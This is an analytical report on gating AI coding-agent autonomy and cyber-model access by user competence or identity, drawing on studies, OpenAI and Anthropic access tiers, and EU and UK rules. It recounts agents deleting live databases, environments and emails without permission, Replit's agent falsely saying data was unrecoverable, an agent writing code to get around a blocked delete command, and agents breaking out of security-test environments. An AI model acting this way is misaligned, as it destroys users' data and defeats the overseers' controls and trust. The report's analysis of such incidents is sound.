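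Self-ratings also failed to predict what students did with AI in a science task, according to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). A workshop improved how students managed their use of the tool, but their self-rated skill barely changed. A vendor that relied on such ratings would have missed the improvement.

Using AI may make people overconfident about their results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern, even though participants could earn money for judging their scores accurately.

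People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their test scores less accurately. But the measure of AI literacy was a questionnaire about one's own abilities, and people who overrate themselves on a questionnaire may also overrate their test scores, whatever they know about AI. The result may therefore not be a reason to avoid giving experts more autonomy.

Overconfidence isn't universal either. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions, whether or not they had used AI. How well people judge themselves may depend on the task and on whether the AI contributed to the score.

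Specific questions about skill may work better than general ones. The programmers in Singapore placed themselves in skill groups by answering questions such as whether they could comfortably write complex programs, and their answers predicted who caught defects. But they had nothing to gain by exaggerating, whereas people applying for full auto-approve would.

### Learning while the AI does the work

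Staging access by competence assumes that newcomers learn during the supervised stage. They may not learn if the agent does the work they would have learned from.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant for help with two coding tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group did not finish the coding tasks significantly faster.

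The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to find an agent's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably gave them good debugging practice.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
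|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

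People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the coding, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that telling people to ask about concepts would prevent the loss.

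Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than chat assistants do, because users need to put less thought into their requests. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and people who work with a library for months may catch up. Shen did the work in an Anthropic research programme, and Tamkin works at Anthropic.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar problem among people solving logic puzzles. They asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was no longer available. Weaker solvers may ask for more help, which could explain part of this difference.

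*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly lets them do. About 37 percent described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills. The survey didn't test those skills, so some developers may have mistaken the agent's ability for their own. They may also have learned things that a quiz on one library wouldn't measure, such as how to set clear standards for an agent's work.

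Time spent in a supervised stage is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned to supervise. Evidence is also mixed on whether working with AI weakens doctors' existing skills. To make its beginner stage teach something, a vendor could have users predict what a command will do before approving it, or find a planted bug without the agent's help. These exercises would take users time, and no one has yet shown that they reduce accidents.

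### Grading users by their behaviour

Anthropic's expertise ratings suggest an easier way to stage access than an exam. A model could read users' past sessions and unlock autonomy for those who seem competent. The June study is weaker evidence for this than its large sample suggests, because a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript.

If the agent misunderstands a reasonable request and makes a mess, the user may grow confused, give vaguer instructions and need more correction. The model may then rate the user as a novice partly because the session went badly. A smooth session may also make an average user look expert. Rating people on earlier sessions and predicting the results of later ones would avoid this problem, and a real gate would have to work this way too.

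Anthropic reports that its ratings correlate in the expected direction with automatic records of each session, and that a stronger model agreed with them in most cases. But two models can share a bias, for example towards people who write fluent technical English. Long sessions are also hard for humans to label reliably, so there is no obvious standard to check the ratings against.

Good work can also hide weak skills, because two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one still practises and the other has stopped. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) linked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, to the entry lists of major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the supervised qualifying rounds admitting programmers who still practise and excluding those who have stopped.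 A vendor could use an occasional supervised test in the same way, though a contest without AI tests programming, which is a somewhat different skill from supervising an agent.

Once people's access depended on a rating, they would also try to raise it. A novice could ask a chatbot to write expert-sounding prompts, with precise requirements and a list of things to verify. These prompts might improve the session, since clear instructions help the agent whoever wrote them, but they would not help the novice recognise a dangerous command.

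Physical signals don't look like a way around this problem. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably showed who would fix a hidden defect. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing when they caught it. But finding and fixing a defect itself takes time, and users who knew that a vendor rewarded pauses could pause without checking anything.

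A gate based on any of these findings would also need frequent updates. Over the seven months of the June study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and success rates rose for people inside and outside software jobs. The experiments on logic problems and on learning Trio both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than today's agents. The February figures no longer describe how people begin sessions, because new sessions on most plans now start in auto mode.

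All the Claude Code data come from one company's customers, and the June study covers only interactive sessions. It excludes programmatic use, in which other software starts the agent and there may be no user to rate. Anthropic says programmatic use is a substantial share of activity, and this use includes some of the most autonomous uses that a gate would need to cover.

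## Agent accidents at Amazon and elsewhere: would a competence gate have helped?

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let a coding agent called Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, which reported the accident, later wrote that Amazon was requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for any change made with AI. Such a rule would be close to a competence gate, but Amazon denies introducing one.

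### Two accounts of the same outages

The newspaper relied on employees and internal documents for its two reports, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* and *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon replied on its website, first about the December interruption and then about the March outages.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
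|---|---|---|
| What caused the December interruption? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted the environment | User error, because a misconfigured role gave too much access, as could happen with any tool |
| Was there a second AI-related accident at AWS? | Yes, according to three employees, involving an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |
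| Did AI cause the retail outages reviewed in March 2026? | A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Do juniors need senior approval for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to the same note | No |

The two accounts of the December accident mostly fit together. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The accident happened only because the agent picked a drastic fix and the permissions let it go ahead. Amazon also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem.

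Amazon is less convincing about March. It describes the cause of the one AI-related incident as "unrelated to AI", although an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. That advice was part of the cause, though Amazon has a point that its systems should not have let one engineer's mistake spread so far. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame access settings instead of the agent.

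The approval rule is harder to settle. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting. The approval rule may also have been in a draft and never taken effect, which would make both accounts true, but this is a guess.

### What Amazon did next

After the December accident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The reviewer can be any qualified colleague, not necessarily a more senior one.

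In March, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical retail systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. These requirements depend on how much damage a change could do, not on the rank of the person making it. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, may have meant these requirements when he promised "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) takes that phrase from CNBC's reporting.

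Amazon has since given its agents more to do. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, which lets several agents carry on with jobs such as software migrations without active supervision (InfoQ, *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents*, 2026). One of Amazon's own teams uses a Kiro agent to investigate alarms at night. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9 percent of the agent's actions only read information and that the team can gate the rest. A person who reviewed only the rest would see about 31 of every 1,000 actions and have more time for each. This would save less time in writing software, which involves many more changes than investigating alarms does.

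In October, Amazon's senior engineers sent its software developers a memo about what the job now requires. They urged everyone to use AI but declined to define good practice with it, because any definition would probably look "antiquated by this time next year" (Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). A company that wrote an exam for agent users would have to rewrite it about once a year.

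The memo also concedes that measures such as the amount of AI use are "deeply flawed" and can do harm when used as targets. Amazon's leaders had earlier set a goal of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Rewarding employees for using agents as much as possible gives them a reason to rush through any checks their employer has.

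### Seniority as a proxy for competence

The case for senior review is that experienced engineers know things about a company's systems that nobody has written down. In the March incident, a colleague who had worked on the system for years might have known that the wiki was out of date. A second reader also helps because they didn't write the change and have less invested in it. A company already knows everyone's job level, so the gate takes no extra work to set up.

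But job level reflects an engineer's whole career, while the Claude Code data link success to expertise in the particular task. A principal engineer who moved to the payments team last week may know less about its database than a junior engineer who has maintained it for a year. Amazon's statements don't give the seniority of the engineers involved in either accident, so we can't tell from them whether the reported rule would have applied.

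The most obvious drawback is the demand on reviewers' time. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six juniors who each submit five changes a day. At ten minutes per change, that takes five hours a day. If agents double the juniors' output, the senior must either spend ten hours a day on reviews or spend only five minutes on each change. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, and several of its engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

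Nolan describes a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly which suggests that senior developers already do much of the repair work. Nearly 30 percent of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 percent of juniors. Juniors may fix less because they notice fewer errors. The survey asked developers about their own use of AI, so reviewing other people's changes would add to this work.

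Rushed reviews may not catch much. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous opinion, but paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A required signature could even make things worse if the junior checks less carefully because a senior will look, and the senior assumes the junior has already checked.

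Juniors also lose the chance to decide whether a change is safe. They will learn something if the reviewer explains each refusal, but a reviewer with 30 changes to check probably won't explain them. The company then has fewer people who can review changes in five years' time.

### Three accidents with other agents

Requiring approval from senior staff would leave the most experienced people unchecked. Two of the three accidents below happened to people who would have passed almost any competence gate.

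Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app in July 2025 on Replit, whose agent writes and runs the software. He told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). It deleted his live database of business contacts anyway, then wrongly told him that it could not restore the data. Replit's rollback feature worked, and The Stack points out that the company's introductory guide already described it.

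Lemkin doesn't seem to be a programmer by trade, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that his chief technology officer had taught him never to touch the production database, which real customers depend on. An exam question about that rule would not have stopped him. A better question would have tested whether he knew the difference between telling an agent to leave a database alone and denying it access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

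The second accident happened to Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, the tool that caused the damage. Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and keeps a file recording what it has built. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose courses cover Terraform and have taught more than 100,000 people. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, to set up a new website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains what went wrong.

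He had left Terraform's record of his live systems on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates as if nothing existed. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old record across, and the agent put it in the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed a single command to delete everything in the record, and he let it run. The record now included his live course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work.

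The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS had kept a copy that customers can't see, and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev knew what the command did, but he was wrong about what it would act on. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he would never have unpacked the live record into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand. His skill didn't help because the agent unpacked the record while he was busy with something else. The agent had also advised him at the start to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. He blames overconfidence in his Terraform skills, which he thinks he still has, and passing a test would probably not have corrected that overconfidence.

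The third user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a trial inbox for weeks and had come to trust it. In February 2026, she let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails in bulk without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

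Yue thinks the real inbox was too large. When a long session fills a model's working memory, the software condenses the earlier messages, and this apparently removed her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. Yue had sensibly given the agent more access only after it had done well on a smaller job. But the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault, so weeks of good results there were little evidence that the agent would work safely on the real one.

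| | Replit | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's skill | Knew the basic rule, apparently not a programmer | Teaches the tool involved | Leads AI alignment work at Meta |
| Permission granted | Could change live data | Could delete live systems without asking | Could delete emails |
| Could the user undo it? | Yes, by rollback | Only with help from AWS | Depends on the email service, since many keep deleted messages for some weeks |
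| Would a competence gate have prevented it? | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Would a narrower permission have prevented it? | Yes, with no access to live data | Yes, with deletion protection switched on | Yes, with no right to delete |
| Would a backup have limited the harm? | Yes, and it did | Yes, if stored separately from the database | Yes |

All three users had told their agents in writing what not to do, but the software didn't enforce any of those instructions. A short lesson on the difference between an instruction and a permission might prevent more accidents than a general exam. Blocking particular commands doesn't always work. Grigorev describes a post about another coding agent that was barred from using a delete command and wrote a small program to delete the files instead. He concludes that an agent should have no way to reach live data, though he hasn't fully separated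 his own systems because he works alone and doesn't want the extra cost.

Separate systems also give beginners somewhere to practise. Grigorev learned to run infrastructure when a busy colleague gave him access to a staging environment, a copy of the company's systems where mistakes did little harm. The colleague then moved Grigorev's finished work to the live system. Compared with reviewing every change, this took very little of the colleague's time and left Grigorev free to make his own decisions.

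Three accidents can't show that skilled people are as dangerous as novices. Yue's became famous partly because of her job, and Grigorev understood his well enough to write it up. A novice who loses family photographs rarely makes the news. Experts may also have more accidents because they use agents more. In the Fastly survey, senior developers released nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as juniors, so at the same accident rate per line, they would each have nearly 2.5 times as many accidents.

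In 2026, agents run by expert staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also entered outside organisations' systems during security tests, according to the evaluation group METR's investigation and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Any competence gate would have admitted those staff. They needed test environments that the agents could not get out of.

### Agents that anyone can download

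A vendor's gate would also have limited reach over OpenClaw, because anyone can download the agent and run it at home, and a user who dislikes a restriction can edit it out of the code or find a version without it. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on people who run whole companies through OpenClaw or leave agents to fix software while they are away from their desks.

A company that supplies the AI model behind such an agent could still refuse service to people who hadn't passed a test. But the company may deal only with an app's developer and not know who is using the app. Some capable models are also free to download, and a person who runs one on their own hardware needs nobody's approval.

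A gate on commercial agents could therefore push some users to other tools. For example, a novice denied access to Claude Code's auto mode might install a free agent that runs commands without any automatic check.

Companies that store the data can limit the damage no matter which agent a customer uses. An email service can keep deleted messages for a month, and a cloud provider can refuse to delete a database until its owner turns off a separate lock. AWS already offered such a lock, but Grigorev turned it on only after the accident. If it had been on by default, he would have had to turn it off before the agent could delete anything.

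## OpenAI's Daybreak: access by verified identity and purpose

The users in those accidents had the same options as anyone else with the same software. In cybersecurity, AI companies already unlock more capabilities for some users than for others, based mainly on checks of who the users are and what they want to do.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

A security engineer and a criminal can make the same request of an AI model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking it to find vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in some code. The engineer may plan to fix the flaws, while the criminal may plan to use them to break in. Restrictions meant to stop criminals also hindered security engineers, so in February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot programme that reduced the restrictions for people it had verified.

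In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also announced higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each access level allowed in May. The first was a request for an exploit, a working attack, for a flaw that was already public. With ordinary access, either OpenAI's filters flagged the request or the model offered safer help instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit. The second was a request to test the exploit on a live website. The model declined this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive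 and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals still faced high refusal rates from the leading models that summer. In August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95 percent. Blue therefore helps mostly with routine defensive work that the filters block by mistake.

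In November, OpenAI released an even stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

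The table shows the tiers in late November 2026, as OpenAI describes them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | None |
| Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models |
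| Red | Organisations only | Authorised attack simulations, controlled vulnerability research | All of those, newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with separate approval | Organisations with Red | The same | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

### What applicants must show

On OpenAI's form, organisations state who they are, who is applying for them and how they intend to use the models. The applicant declares that the answers are true, then has a government-issued ID checked and gives basic details about the business. OpenAI also requires the organisation to report any later changes. Reviewers may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the tasks it wants help with. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

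Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a passkey (a cryptographic sign-in credential) that stays on a physical security key and can't be copied to another device. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to set one up. When OpenAI announced its account-security rules in May, organisations had the easier option of attesting that their own sign-in system resisted phishing.

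Competence plays a small part. OpenAI asks organisations about their capabilities and considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it doesn't set an exam or publish a minimum standard. Both criteria seem better suited to judging how much good applicants could do than how likely they are to make a mistake. OpenAI would probably admit a careless engineer from a respected security firm, and it requires even brilliant researchers to identify themselves. Daybreak is therefore mainly a trust gate, like the Swiss firearm licence.

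### Why accidents need a different gate

Suppose 1,000 applicants include five criminals and 100 honest people careless enough to point an agent at the wrong network. An identity check might deter four of the criminals, but nearly all the careless people would pass it. An exam might keep out 80 of the careless people, but all five criminals could pass if they were skilled enough. Without a check on intentions, an exam would admit skilled attackers, who are more dangerous than the clumsy ones it would turn away.

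In OpenAI's own example of a live test, a tester who had passed every identity check could still break into a stranger's server by mistyping the website's address. At a lower tier, the model would have refused, preventing the accident. Approval therefore removes one protection against honest mistakes along with the obstacle to legitimate work.

OpenAI tries to prevent such accidents by controlling the agent. It recommends that customers run security work in a sandbox, specify which systems the agent may touch, and enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. It also "strongly" encourages them to switch from full-access mode to auto-review, which checks risky actions before they run. Approval doesn't depend on following this advice, so a Daybreak user can apparently still combine a permissive model with very little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes another safeguard, training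 the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

Daybreak changes which requests a model refuses, but not how long an agent may work without asking. It is a precedent for giving users different capabilities, but a much weaker one for giving their agents different amounts of autonomy.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with a small group of organisations when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project's founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 initial partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

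On 6 October, Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Glasswing members move to one called Specialized Access. Anthropic says organisations using its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are eligible for Defense Access.

Users without approval can still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known ones. Automatic filters may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. Anthropic describes the programme as for "qualifying security professionals", so, like Daybreak, it considers a person's occupation, which is at most a proxy for how careful they are.

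Every Anthropic tier gives access to the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Members of OpenAI's lower Blue tier can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with the same safeguards as everyone else. An independent researcher in OpenAI's program therefore gets fewer refusals only by choosing an older or less capable model.

### People who can't get in

Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions for a few individuals. This was less clear in August, when the company described both tiers as available to "approved individuals and organizations". A freelancer who finds security flaws may need the same tools as a large firm's security team, but OpenAI can hold a firm to a contract and make it responsible for its staff. That is a sensible reason to prefer organisations, but it is unrelated to the freelancer's competence.

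The identity check also excludes people for reasons unrelated to skill or intentions. OpenAI's general rules for such checks, listed in *API Organization Verification*, require an original, unexpired government ID from a supported country and rule out photocopies and digital driving licences. Daybreak itself is unavailable in some regions. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum thread about access to OpenAI's API, one user asked whether a Russian passport would count and whether it mattered where its holder lived. Another complained that Persona, the company that runs the checks, gave very little information about which countries it supported.

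A 16-year-old who is good at finding security flaws has to wait two years to qualify for Daybreak. Teenagers and people with the wrong passport can do little to become eligible, whereas someone who fails a driving test can take more lessons.

Others seem to meet the published conditions and still fail. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* (Alenezi), a certified bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards for reporting flaws, described an ID check that kept failing and restarting. Another user had similar trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an iPhone or iPad, which points to a technical fault in at least some cases.

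The person who started a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had held trusted access since April. Their work account couldn't use the new security settings, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, which then failed verification. This may be because OpenAI's general rules allow each person to verify only one account, and this person had presumably already verified the work account.

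Another user in that thread recorded the data that passed between the browser and OpenAI. The records listed the account as eligible before the identity check, and the verification as "failed" afterwards. The user accepted that the failure might be genuine and asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly. According to the user, support staff repeatedly said they couldn't override the result, explain it or offer an appeal.

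OpenAI's help pages confirm that staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. An explanation could teach a fraudster what to change, which is a reason for secrecy. But in April OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it wouldn't decide arbitrarily who gets access. Rejected applicants can't tell whether it applied such criteria to them.

OpenAI has also admitted to a technical problem in its verification process. It fixed the problem, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. The account owners had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

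These complaints can't show how common wrongful refusals are, because they come from a handful of individuals and people who pass a check rarely post about it. Small organisations can also hire an approved partner such as Accenture, since OpenAI lets partners build its cyber models into services for customers. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in Daybreak credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can seek subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither money nor access to a model.

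### Borrowed accounts

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check links an account to a real person, and a hardware key protects later logins. A thief with the password can't get in without the key, but an owner can share the account by lending out the key, or by signing in and letting someone else type.

OpenAI relies partly on contracts to stop this. Its terms for organisations forbid them to share or sell access without written consent and make them responsible for everything done through their accounts. If a breach of the terms harms someone else, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and any liability cap in its main contract does not apply. This should deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it will matter less to a criminal who has bought an account under someone else's name.

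GPT-6 Cyber has a stronger technical barrier. Organisations that reach it through OpenAI's API must send requests from approved internet addresses, so a stolen or resold access key alone won't work elsewhere. A dishonest employee could still relay an outsider's requests through the company's network, and OpenAI would have to detect this by monitoring what the model is doing. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

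### Exams that AI can sit

A competence gate would need these identity checks too, or a skilled friend could take the test for the candidate. It would also have to check that the answers didn't come from an AI system. An online exam on how to supervise a coding agent would be especially easy to cheat on, because the agent could probably answer most of the questions.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international professional body, has already faced this problem. It introduced remote exams during the Covid pandemic, but announced in December 2025 that it would stop offering them from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were becoming too sophisticated for its safeguards. ACCA chose to bring candidates back into exam halls even though it had professional invigilators and could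 end a cheat's career. Its decision doesn't show how many candidates cheated.

Testing users in person would be expensive for an AI company. At an assumed $40 per seat, testing one million users would cost $40 million, and people who live far from a test centre would also pay for travel. As with Ohio's driving schools, distance would probably keep some people from taking the test.

Examiners could instead let candidates use AI and ask them to find mistakes planted in an agent's work. A candidate might pass by giving the work to a second agent for review. If they would do the same on the job, this isn't obviously cheating, and the second agent may make them a safer user. But then the company could run the second agent for everyone, as Anthropic does with auto mode's automatic check, and skip the exam.

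### What the companies have published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many people apply, what share they refuse, or how often approved users misuse their access. In April, OpenAI gave a target of "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, not a count of approvals, and Anthropic's figures for Glasswing cover only organisations that joined.

There are more figures on benefits. By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 per partner. This is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show that restricting access prevented any attacks. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed, and software becomes safer only when someone writes a patch and users install it.

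Restricting access may be worthwhile even if attackers eventually get equally capable models. OpenAI launched the programme in February to give defenders a head start, expecting that many such models would soon be widely available, including some that anyone could download. Defenders can use the delay to repair software before more people can attack it, whereas delay in graduated driver licensing may only move crashes to a later age. The companies could measure the benefit to defenders by reporting how many of the flaws were patched before anyone exploited them.

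Testing whether identity checks keep out dangerous users would be harder, because the companies can't observe what rejected applicants would have done with access. OpenAI's verification error may make a partial test possible. If people who should have failed the check got in, OpenAI could compare their rate of misuse warnings with that of properly verified users during the period when both groups had Blue access. Similar rates would suggest that the check was excluding many people for little benefit.

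## Laws and proposals that stage the operator or the agent instead

OpenAI reserves its most permissive cybersecurity models for organisations, which it can hold to a contract. Lawmakers often reason the same way. They can make a company responsible for its staff, restrict an AI system until it has proved reliable, or limit the damage any one action can do, instead of testing every user.

### What the EU AI Act asks of employers

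Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to companies that supply AI systems and to "deployers", the people or organisations that use them professionally. It requires both to do their best to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy". How much is enough depends on what the staff already know, how they use the system and whom it affects. A bank might give a short course to clerks who summarise letters and longer training to engineers whose agents can change account records.

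The AI literacy duty took effect in February 2025. According to the European Commission's guidance, employers don't have to obtain certificates or measure what their staff know. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a softer version, which would leave it to the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Neither version requires employers to base an employee's permissions on what they learned in training.

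Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Without authority, a junior recruiter might see that the software is rejecting good applicants but not be allowed to overrule it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

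Article 26 is close to a competence gate, except that the employer decides who is competent. An employer knows the job better than an outside examiner, but it may be tempted to approve whoever is available. The Act counters this with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so good evidence on whether these overseers prevent harm probably won't be available soon.

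The Act leaves out many of the people a user gate would cover. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer and has none of these duties. A coding agent also doesn't count as high-risk just because it could delete a company's database.

### Financial agents in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also puts the responsibility on companies. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time.

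A company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). A start-up whose agent only explains how mortgages work might therefore not need authorisation until the agent starts applying for mortgages.

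Banks also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. The FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent. These questions concern the customer's consent rather than their skill at supervising an agent.

On 30 November, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and outlined good and poor practice for firms (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The FCA is mostly applying existing duties to agents. Its *The Mills Review*, which examined how AI will change retail financial services, predicted that consumers would soon have agents acting for them but found no need to "rush to write rules". The position is too new to have results. Much will depend on enforcement, since FINRA already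 had a rule on options approval when Robinhood's bots were approving almost anyone.

### From drone pilots to drone companies

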